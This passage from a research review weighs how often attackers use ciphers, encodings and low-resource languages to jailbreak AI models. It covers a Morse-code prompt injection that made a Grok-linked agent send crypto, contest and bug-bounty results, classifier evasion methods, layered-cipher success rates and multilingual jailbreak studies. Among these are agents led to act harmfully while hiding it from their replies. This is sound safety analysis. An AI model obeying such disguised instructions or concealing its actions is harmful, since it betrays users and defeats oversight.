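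The payment is recorded on a public blockchain, but the evidence that the attacker used Morse code is weaker. His post is gone, and CryptoSlate's reporters could not inspect it. Other accounts suggest he may have combined Morse with unusual formatting. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* also describes a Morse code prompt, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little independent support.

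Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned and that he would discuss the rest with the DRB community. At the reported values, the remaining 20% would be worth $30,000–40,000.

This was a prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions into text an AI system processes so that the system acts on them. It doesn't fit the usual definition of a jailbreak, because Grok's safety training shouldn't make it refuse to translate Morse code. The translated sentence did harm only because a system with permission to spend money was reading Grok's replies. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored those replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left the block out when they rewrote the software. Keeping the block, limiting spending or allowing payments only to approved recipients could have stopped the payment, even if the instruction had been in plain English from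 the beginning.

It is unclear how much the Morse code helped. It may have prevented Grok from recognising a payment instruction before repeating it, but a request to repeat the same sentence in English might also have worked. The published accounts don't compare the two. If they are right about the Morse code, someone used an encoding outside a research setting and caused a financial loss. Apruzzese and colleagues had searched the same incident database for harm from adversarial examples and found none. Prompt injection is a different kind of attack from adversarial examples, but this case weakens any claim that disguised inputs matter only in laboratories.

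The case also suggests that checking a model's replies could catch encoded attacks. Grok decoded the message before the harm occurred, so its reply could have been checked in plain English. That wouldn't work if the reply were encoded too.

### Who leaves a record

The accounts from OALABS, Gambit, Talos, Google and OpenAI describe how 15 attackers tried to get past safeguards, counting each group as one. None of the methods they describe is an encoding, a cipher or translation into a low-resource language. Fifteen attackers is a small sample, even though one of them left more than 1,000 sessions. Even if 18% of all attackers used one of these disguises, a random sample of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. This sample isn't random, so the true share could be higher.

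This sample may be biased toward careless attackers, because OALABS, Gambit and Talos could study these people only because they left their records exposed. An attacker who conceals his requests from an AI company may also be more likely to delete his logs. But Talos found skilled operators as well as novices, and a novice can copy a cipher prompt without understanding it, so carelessness alone doesn't convincingly explain the absence of ciphers.

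The type of work may matter more. Most of the recovered logs come from agents that work on a task through many commands and corrections. An attacker who wanted to disguise all of it would have to encode hundreds of prompts and make sure the agent still understood them. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied used Claude Code, so many cyber attackers would face the same inconvenience. By contrast, someone who wanted one dangerous recipe might need to disguise only a few questions.

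Hackers can also pass as legitimate users more easily than most attackers. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models must also support people who look for security flaws professionally. A company can hire someone to break into its network, and that person may type much the same requests as a criminal. Far fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for help making a nerve agent, so a claim of permission should be less persuasive in that case. None of the 15 attackers was seeking a chemical or biological weapon. Their success with plain language supports the realism view for cybercrime, but is much weaker evidence about what someone seeking such a weapon would try after a refusal.

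## What people use when invited to attack

Records of known attackers contain little evidence of what people do when persuasion rarely gets past the safeguards. Contests and bug bounties provide some, because participants' only task is to break the system and some organisers use strong defences. Organisers can also record failed attempts, which incident reports often leave out. But participants may not choose the methods a criminal would.

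### Students against a small model

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes an exercise with 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B-instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included eliciting gender bias, getting instructions for physical harm and making the model reveal a hidden word. The students wrote mostly in Italian and produced 1,364 dialogues, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques by hand.

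| Family of techniques | Dialogues | Share of all dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fictional framing | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Distraction and overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| False or escalating context | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
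| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most dialogues combined several techniques. Role-play and fiction were the most common, as expected from the public chat logs. The encoding and obfuscation family includes Base64 and low-resource languages, but also misspellings, synonyms, paraphrases, split words and requests hidden in computer code. The share of dialogues that used a cipher, an encoding or a low-resource language was therefore probably well below 10%.

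This family had the lowest success rate of the seven, but with only 13 successes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. That range includes the overall rate of 13.6%.

Which disguises worked is also unclear. The family includes trigger phrases, short strings that reliably set off unsafe answers. Students used these on their own in 41 dialogues and succeeded in 12. If those 12 are among the family's 13 successes, the other disguises together succeeded once in 98 dialogues. But Giarrusso and colleagues have a separate category for triggers that earlier researchers had found automatically. That category also has 12 successes, so they may have counted the same dialogues there.

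Students may have avoided ciphers because of the target model, which had 7 billion parameters and probably read Base64 no better than GPT-3.5 did. A student who tried an encoding and got nonsense back had little reason to spend more of the two hours on it.

### Large public contests

HackAPrompt, an early and much larger contest, shows how strongly rules can influence what people try. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts in 2023. Each of the ten challenges gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, and the contestant had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. This is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, since the phrase was harmless.

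The scoring deducted points for every token, so a cipher that needed an explanation and examples put a contestant at a disadvantage. Prizes also affected which models people attacked. GPT-3 was the default in the practice area but received only 55,854 prompts. ChatGPT, which doubled the score, received 276,506, and FlanT5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize, received 227,801.

In one challenge, the defence put a backslash before every character contestants typed, which broke English words into separate letters that the model struggled to read. Contestants got past this filter by switching to Chinese, because a single Chinese character can carry the meaning of a whole word. Chinese is a high-resource language, so this was not a low-resource attack.

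Schulhoff and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 1,000 of the prompts, and its labels matched their own about 75% of the time. Almost every prompt contained a plain instruction or a combination of them. The paper's text and a chart caption list different types as the next most common, but neither is an encoding.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more recent contest, in which 464 red-teamers of varying experience attacked 13 leading models for a share of $40,000. They hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

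AI models labelled the attempts using a list of 27 strategies, with an average of four per attempt. Each share below is a strategy's count divided by the total number of attempts.

| Strategy | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a valid-sounding reason | 138,511 | 51.0% | 3.5% |
| Ordering the agent to act silently | 119,485 | 44.0% | 3.0% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 41.0% | 3.4% |
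| Encoding or obfuscating text | 24,829 | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Faking the agent's own reasoning | 13,878 | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 9,263 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Switching language | 1,550 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Encoded text succeeded at about the same rate as a respectable excuse, but participants used the excuse more than five times as often. They rarely switched language, and doing so was unsuccessful. The example Dziemian and colleagues give is in Japanese, which has abundant training text. The encoding category also includes invisible characters and web-page styling that hide an instruction from a person looking at the page. These are useful in a prompt injection but have no obvious purpose when someone is typing their own request to a chatbot.

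The labels overlap so much that these success rates can't isolate the effect of any one strategy. The shares may also reflect a few people's habits, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Fiction appeared in half of the Sapienza dialogues but in only 3.4% of attempts here. The task probably explains much of that difference, because an instruction hidden in an email has to look as if it belongs there.

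The organisers asked AI companies to switch off any safety classifiers around their models. Participants used encoding or obfuscation in about 9% of attempts, even though no classifier was blocking plain wording.

### Experts against a safety classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original version had one classifier that checked the prompt and another that checked the reply as the model wrote it, and could cut the reply off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on artificial examples, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. They also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code with the model.

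In a bug bounty, 405 people, including academics and experienced red-teamers, were invited to attack a prototype. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They were offered up to $15,000 for finding a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants tried encodings, text inside images, role-play, DAN prompts and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

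The best reports mostly used two other methods. Some participants reworded harmful questions to look innocent, and others got very long answers, which earned points from the automatic grader through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that people had attacked the weakest part of the system, which appeared to be the grading. Ciphers were not the winning method even though participants faced a strong classifier, perhaps because its developers had trained it to expect them. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for normal use.

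Ciphers did better in a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question had more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration probably used the later version of the classifiers, which was much less strict than the prototype.

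Anthropic lists ciphers and encodings first among the most successful strategies. The others are role-play, replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. The list has no counts, so its order may not be a ranking, and a successful strategy may not have been common.

According to Anthropic, participants used the ciphers to get past the classifier that checked replies. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, the disguise had to keep the model itself from refusing. In the demonstration, the model also had to write its answer in a form that the classifier would not recognise. A disguise can therefore be useful even when the model would have answered the same question in plain English, if a classifier would have blocked that answer.

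Later tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two classes of similar attacks that beat the original design. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a question through a longer text, such as a computer program, and had the model reassemble them. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for chemicals. A classifier given only the answer could be trained to recognise Base64, but it could not decode substitutions from a private list.

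Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that checks each answer together with the question. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older system, but only two in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five. Including two later versions that also check questions and answers together, the total is eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence of an improvement, although the questions and bounty rules had changed by then. The counts do not separate ciphers from other methods, so we can't tell from them whether red-teamers gave up on disguises.

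Ciphers are most common among the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues assembled in May 2026 to measure how much of its ability a model keeps when jailbroken. Nineteen of them (68%) use ciphers, which in their paper include encodings. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked working safeguards through Anthropic's bug bounty or at the British and American government AI institutes. The rest came from research papers, including those by Wei and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues.

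Zhu and colleagues chose this set to cover a broad range of techniques, so, like Iyer and colleagues' list of attack types, it doesn't show how often red-teamers use each method. Zhu and colleagues consider Boundary Point Jailbreaking the strongest attack against working classifiers. It automatically searches for text that, when placed in front of a question, stops the classifier from flagging it. The attack leaves the question itself unchanged, so it is not a cipher.

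### Whether defences drive the choice

Zhu and colleagues write that better safeguards have forced attackers to develop more complex jailbreaks. Ciphers in particular may become common only once a safety classifier blocks plain wording. If so, ciphers are scarce in chat logs and attackers' records partly because of the defences in place at the time. They could then become more common on a service that installs a classifier, even if its users stayed the same.

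The word "only" is too strong, because obfuscation already appeared in about a tenth of the Sapienza dialogues and of the attempts on AI agents. But perhaps few of those were strictly ciphers, so a weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true. The bug bounty also shows that a classifier that can recognise ciphers need not push people towards them.

The contests better fit the narrower claim that people use a disguise when it gets past a particular check. HackAPrompt contestants turned to Chinese when the software broke up English words. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers who scattered a question through a program could also disguise the answer if needed to get past the reply classifier. In the bounty, innocent-sounding paraphrases worked better than codes, which the developers had prepared for.

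A game called Gandalf, in which players try to get a secret password out of a chatbot, comes closest to an experiment on this question. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports on 279,675 prompts collected from 15,448 players in October and November 2024. The study randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and randomised the order of three defences: a filter that blocks certain words, a second model that looks for malicious behaviour, and longer instructions to keep the secret. In one example, a player facing the word filter asks for the password backwards, and the filter misses it because the reversed password no longer matches the blocked text.

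Because the ordering was random, a difference in how often players use disguises against each defence could be attributed to the defence itself. Pfister and colleagues classified the attacks by technique and released the prompts, so other researchers could make the comparison. But the result might not apply to dangerous instructions, because reversing one word is easy, while a long technical answer in cipher can contain errors that the attacker won't notice. Each level also gave players a hint about the defence, whereas an attacker on a commercial service would have to work out what the defence was.

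Without such a comparison, the difference between the Sapienza students and the red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's system could have several other explanations. One is that the models differed as well as the defences. Claude could read and write codes that Minerva probably could not, so ciphers might have been more useful against Claude even without a classifier.

Prizes may also have favoured ciphers. In Anthropic's demonstration, the first person to get answers to all eight questions won $10,000, but the first to do so with a universal jailbreak won $20,000. A cipher suits a universal jailbreak, which someone who wants only one answer doesn't need. The automatic grader also helped, because participants could use it to check whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether the model had garbled something.

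Participants may have tried attacks they had read about. The Sapienza students were taking a course on AI, and the organisers let them use triggers from published research. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge of existing techniques may have led different participants to similar attacks. By 2025, anyone could find papers on Base64, Morse code and invented ciphers. Some participants may therefore have used ciphers more because researchers had written about them than because they worked better than plain language.

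Rules that reward novelty would have a similar effect. Bug bounties generally pay for flaws the company doesn't already know about, and the main prizes in Anthropic's demonstration went only to the first person to succeed, so a participant who copied a well-known role-play prompt was unlikely to win either kind of reward. Most criminals have no such reason to be original. The way researchers count attacks can also exaggerate variety. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario, so a prompt that many people pasted unchanged would count once, while each small variation on an encoding would count separately.

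An AI company could separate these explanations by comparing its traffic before and after it introduces a classifier. If the classifier causes people to use ciphers, the share of traffic that uses them should rise in the topics the classifier covers and stay about the same in others. The comparison would involve no prizes, and the company could keep the same model throughout.

Even a large shift of this kind might barely affect the overall count, because Anthropic's classifiers cover only a narrow range of weapons topics. In a month-long trial on ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues' latest version flagged 0.05% of queries, and some of those were probably harmless. If users resubmitted every flagged query once in a cipher, ciphers would make up about 0.05% of queries across the service, although they would be the usual way of asking about the subjects the classifier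 blocks.

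## Whether the attacks still work and give useful answers

A cipher that gets past a classifier can win a contest, but it helps an attacker only if the model understands the question and answers it correctly. The 2023 experiments mostly measured whether the model answered. Later studies measured this on newer models, and some also checked whether the answers were useful.

### Eight open-weight models

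In October 2026 MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which compares encoding with other attacks. The study tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model received 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. Across all the models, 11.1% of answers were unsafe when the prompts were plain, and 18.7% were unsafe across all the attacks.

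| Kind of attack | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None (plain prompts) | 11.1% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas (the request sits inside a structured format) | 32.8% |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | between 12.0% and 14.9% |

Compared with plain prompts, role-play roughly tripled the rate, while encoding raised it by less than four percentage points. At face value, this supports the realists' claim that easier methods work better.

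The rates are hard to trust, though, because the AI judges that scored the answers made many mistakes. On a set of answers that people had also labelled, the judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At that false alarm rate, they would have flagged 37.9% of answers even if every answer had been safe, which is more than any row of the table shows. The formula for correcting a filter's count therefore gives a negative result for every row. The judges must have raised false alarms less often in the main test, but it is unclear how much less often.

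Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, but consider the judging stable enough to compare models. Comparing attacks is riskier because the errors may differ between attacks. For example, if a model gave a harmful answer in code and the judges failed to decode it, they would count it as safe.

The low rates for encoding may also mean that some models couldn't read the prompts, as Maple and colleagues point out. Three of the five larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to plain prompts. The results don't show whether these models recognised the jailbreaks and refused, misunderstood the prompts, or gave answers that the judges misread.

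The way the team chose between versions of an attack could have put encoding at a further disadvantage. When an attack had several versions, they kept the ones that worked best on three trial models, two of which had only 7 and 9 billion parameters. This favours encodings simple enough for a small model to read, which developers of larger models are most likely to have covered in safety training.

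### The capability threshold

A model that can't read a cipher gives a harmless reply because it doesn't know what the user wants. A more capable model can read the request and may answer it if its refusals don't extend to that form of text. If the model has also been trained to refuse harmful requests in that form, it refuses. A cipher's success rate can therefore rise and later fall as models improve. Researchers call the point at which a model can read the cipher a capability threshold.

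Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, measured decoding and unsafe answers side by side, and a later version of their paper includes GPT-5. They used 50 prompts from AdvBench, the test set that Yong and colleagues had translated. To each they added a sentence that contained nothing harmful but nudged the model towards answering. These are the results for plain prompts and for ROT13, the letter shift that GPT-4 often failed to read in 2023:

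| Model | Unsafe answers, plain prompt | ROT13 prompts decoded | Unsafe answers, ROT13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The small Llama model answered most of the plain requests but couldn't decode the ROT13 versions, so the cipher made it much safer. Effects like this could explain some of the negative results in the MLCommons benchmark. GPT-4o refused every plain request but answered about a quarter of them when they were written in ROT13. GPT-5 decoded most of the ROT13 prompts and gave no unsafe answers. The figure for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, is probably too high, because the judge often counted harmful material in the model's reasoning even when the final answer contained none.

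The decoding rates may understate what the models can read. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models to decode text without acting on it. With the Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly reproduced 99% of harmless texts but only 64% of harmful instructions. The letter shift is no harder to undo when the text is harmful, so Claude probably read many of the harmful instructions it didn't reproduce and declined to write them out. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another commercial model from 2024, reproduced only 4% of the harmless texts. Whether a cipher attack was worth trying could therefore have depended on which company's model it targeted.

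Handa and colleagues also tested their own ciphers. Yuan and colleagues had found in 2023 that invented letter ciphers failed, but by the time of Handa's study some models could use an unfamiliar cipher once it was explained. The most effective invented cipher drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o 40% of the time. When the researchers added a second cipher on top of it, the rate rose to 78%, and GPT-4o still decoded 92% of the prompts.

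GPT-5 gave no unsafe answers in 400 attempts with eight single ciphers and encodings. Across 12 layered versions, it gave 14 unsafe answers in 600 attempts, or 2.3%. The paper's introduction and conclusion cite a rate of 8%, which comes from the most successful version, where two layers produced four unsafe answers in 50 attempts. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, misclassified some replies, but it flagged none of the 400 single-cipher replies, so false alarms probably don't account for all 14.

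Handa and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable to complex attacks as they get better at reasoning. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but GPT-5 fits it poorly, because it decoded between 72% and 82% of the layered prompts and still refused nearly all of them. Better reasoning lets a model read more ciphers, but it may also help the model recognize a harmful request once it has decoded it. However, the 14 unsafe answers suggest that a model can refuse reliably in familiar ciphers and less reliably in harder ones, so testing only Base64 and ROT13 may make a model look safer than it is.

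### Closed models and their safeguards

Most people use the strongest closed models through a company's own service, where the company can add classifiers and other checks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested such models in June and July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They combined 67 techniques, including role-play, false authority, encodings and translation, into 1,500 attacks. A random procedure built 1,000 of these, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500.

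The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields. They estimated the cost of finding a universal attack by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one |
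|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These totals don't show how well encodings worked on Grok and Gemini, because each attack combined several techniques and the published breakdown identifies techniques only by number. The zeros are more informative because they cover every technique in the set. By the rule of three, finding no universal attack among 1,000 random ones means that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations would be universal. The limit is somewhat higher in practice, because the automatic grader missed 24% of the successes that people found in a sample of replies.

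The test also left out the attacks most likely to work on strong models. Timm and colleagues used at most one encoding or other transformation per attack, because chaining them tended to produce prompts that models couldn't read. In Handa and colleagues' study, GPT-5 could read most prompts with two layers and gave unsafe answers to some of them, but it gave none to prompts that used any of the eight single ciphers and encodings. Timm and colleagues also excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost far more to run. The test also wouldn't count a cipher as universal if it worked on only half of the questions in a field, although that might be enough for someone with a single question.

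The May 2026 study by Anthropic researchers gives some direct evidence on whether ciphers get past working classifiers. Zhu and colleagues assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people attacking live safeguards, ran each one on 25 harmful biology prompts, and checked whether Anthropic's classifier blocked the exchange. Most jailbreaks, including most of the ciphers, almost never got through, but complex ciphers could do much better. One got past the classifier between 52% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. This rate counts every exchange the classifier didn't block, so it could include some in which the model refused or misread the question.

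### Empty answers in early studies

An attack that gets past every safeguard may still produce a useless answer. Yong and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 43% of requests in Scots Gaelic, and had printed the beginning of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, with no usable information about explosives. They saw similar results for several other jailbreaks.

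They blamed the scoring, since many studies counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. That criticism is a little harsh on Yong and colleagues, whose annotators had a separate category for unclear replies. But an annotator can tell that an answer is about bombs without checking whether it would help anyone build one.

Souly and colleagues proposed a score that also depends on quality:

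score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but is slightly specific (0.25) and moderately convincing (0.5) scores 0.375. Incoherent replies and refusals both score 0.

The score was tested against the median ratings that five paid people gave 1,361 replies. The replies were to 17 kinds of jailbreak, including translation into low-resource languages and attacks from Wei and colleagues. Searching for refusal phrases, a common method at the time, overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new score overstated it by an average of 0.01.

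The gap arose partly because the jailbreaks made the models worse at answering. In two further experiments, Souly and colleagues found that rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced a model's ability to respond to them. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past safety training tended to reduce it most. High success rates from 2023 and early 2024 therefore made the attacks look more dangerous than they were, at least where the researchers hadn't read the answers closely.

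Grading the quality of a harmful answer is difficult, since few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon are right, and nobody should test them by following them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, where the correct answers are known. They then used jailbreaks to get past those refusals and marked the answers. The tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

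jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but they reduced accuracy by up to 92%. This reduction is relative to the model's normal accuracy, so a model that drops from 80% of questions right to 60% has lost 25%.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between methods, and ciphers didn't cause the largest losses. Zhu and colleagues report that the study found almost no loss from showing the model many examples of compliance, and losses above 90% from methods in which another AI model rewrites the request. A rewritten request can drift from the original question, so the model may correctly answer something the attacker didn't ask.

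### What frontier models retain

Zhu and colleagues measured the same tax on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, in place of dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking, such as having the model reason first or decode the question explicitly, and kept the best result.

Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points) when jailbroken, averaged over the jailbreaks and question sets. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every set when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker who gets past a new model's safeguards may therefore receive better answers than a legitimate user got from an older model.

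Complex ciphers reduce a model's capability more than other attacks do. The losses from role-play and prompt injection fell to single digits with Sonnet 4, the next model up from Haiku 4.5, and stayed there. The losses from complex ciphers shrank more slowly as models improved. The cipher that got past the classifier most of the time reduced the model's capability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which leaves the question in plain text, got past it at least 92% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%.

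Ciphers seem to reduce a model's accuracy more when the model decodes them poorly and when the question requires more reasoning. In transcripts from three of the models, a model tended to answer more accurately in the ciphers it decoded more successfully (a correlation of 0.79). The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 21.8% on the questions that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models reasoned poorly when they had to write out their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately. A model that can reason in ordinary text before replying avoids part of that problem, which may be why maximum reasoning effort helped Opus 4.6 so much.

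The averages could overstate or understate what an attacker would get. Zhu and colleagues picked the best of ten ways of asking by checking the answers, which an attacker who doesn't know the answers can't do. Multiple-choice scores also hide some of the damage. With four options, a model that understood nothing would still get about a quarter right. If it normally scored 60%, its measured loss would be only 58%, although it would be useless on an open question. A model also needs to give only one letter to answer a multiple-choice question, while it has many chances to make a mistake when writing a long set of instructions in cipher.

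Jailbreaks appear to hurt performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals carry out a biology task as an agent. The jailbreaks they tried reduced its performance by an average of 40%. Those jailbreaks weren't limited to ciphers, and one experiment can't establish a general rate, but the result fits the guess that hackers who direct agents through hundreds of steps have little use for disguising their requests.

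### How much of the realism argument survives

Cipher attacks no longer produce garbled answers when they put short questions to the strongest models. They still do with small models, and they often did in 2023, which is partly why realists could dismiss them. Zhu and colleagues recommend that AI companies stop relying on garbled answers when they argue that a model is safe, and their evidence supports that advice, although they tested only Claude models. A loss of 7.7% makes little difference to expected harm compared with the success rate, which for ciphers ranged from 0% to 88% on the AdvBench prompts that Handa and colleagues used.

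The evidence that attackers have easier options is stronger. A cipher is useful mainly against a model that can read it, would refuse the plain request and is outside the attacker's control. Many open-weight models don't meet the last condition, because an attacker can retrain them or download a version that someone else has retrained. Souly and colleagues used one such model, Dolphin, because it readily gave high-quality harmful answers. Attackers can also switch between closed models. In July 2026, an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refused could have turned to Grok 4.5, for which random combinations of public techniques produced a universal jailbreak for an estimated $58.

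That option is less attractive to someone who needs an ability that only the best-protected models have. That person has to get past a classifier, and most of the ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested would not help. The one that usually got through reduced the model's capability by about a third. The weakened model may still be good enough for checking a fact, but much less useful for a procedure in which one wrong step ruins the result. Boundary Point Jailbreaking would work better than any of these ciphers, but it takes an automated search with many queries to the live system, whereas a person can invent a cipher by hand.

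## Low-resource languages as attack and as ordinary use

Unlike Base64, low-resource languages are used in everyday conversation. Millions of people speak Zulu, and hundreds of millions speak Bengali. An English speaker who puts a harmful request through Google Translate and a Zulu speaker who asks the same question can send identical messages. If the model refuses less reliably in Zulu, both may get a harmful answer, although only the English speaker was trying to get past a safeguard. A company could refuse every message in cipher and few customers would notice, but refusing every message in Zulu would shut out the people who speak it.

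### Speakers and attackers in 2023

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested both situations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from the opening lines of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. Deng and colleagues ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1% of it, so they counted as low-resource. (The classification that Yong and colleagues used puts Bengali in the middle group.)

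In Deng and colleagues' "unintentional" scenario, the model received only the translated prompt. In their "intentional" scenario, it also received a popular role-play jailbreak in English. Google Translate put the answers into English, and GPT-4 then judged them.

| What the model received | Unsafe answers, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Chinese, Italian or Vietnamese prompt | 4.34% | 3.60% |
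| Arabic, Korean or Thai prompt | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Bengali, Swahili or Javanese prompt | 14.92% | 10.16% |
| English prompt with role-play | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| Prompt in the nine other languages with role-play | 80.92% | 40.71% |

The paper's abstract puts the low-resource risk at about three times the high-resource risk, but the high-resource group excludes English. Compared with English, the low-resource rate was about 24 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 11 times as high for GPT-4. Those ratios are uncertain because the English rates represent only two and three failures out of 315, respectively. Resource level is also only a rough guide to risk. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the Bengali prompts but to an average of about 8% of the Swahili and Javanese prompts, which is below the rate for the better-resourced Arabic, Korean and Thai.

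"Unintentional" is a slightly misleading name. Most of the prompts came from red-teamers trying to provoke a harmful answer, so the scenario represents people who ask for something harmful without disguising it. The result doesn't mean that one in ten of a Bengali speaker's everyday questions got a dangerous reply. But some people who send such prompts are in danger. In one example, the user asked how to self-harm without anyone noticing, and ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese but not in Thai or Swahili.

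In the intentional scenario, the role-play caused most of the increase in unsafe responses. It raised GPT-4's rate in English from under 1% to 28%, and translating the request raised it further, to 41%. When Deng and colleagues also translated the role-play instructions, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest falls in the low-resource languages. They suggest the model understood the translated instructions less well. An attacker would therefore have done better to translate only the request.

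Deng and colleagues also counted a prompt as successful if it worked in any of the nine languages. Under this rule, GPT-4's rate was 79.05% with role-play and 27.30% without it. The first figure is almost the same as Yong and colleagues' 79.04% only by coincidence, since Yong and colleagues used different prompts, four languages and no role-play.

### How much traffic is in these languages

Zhao and colleagues used language-detection software to label every turn in WildChat, and they published the same breakdown for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

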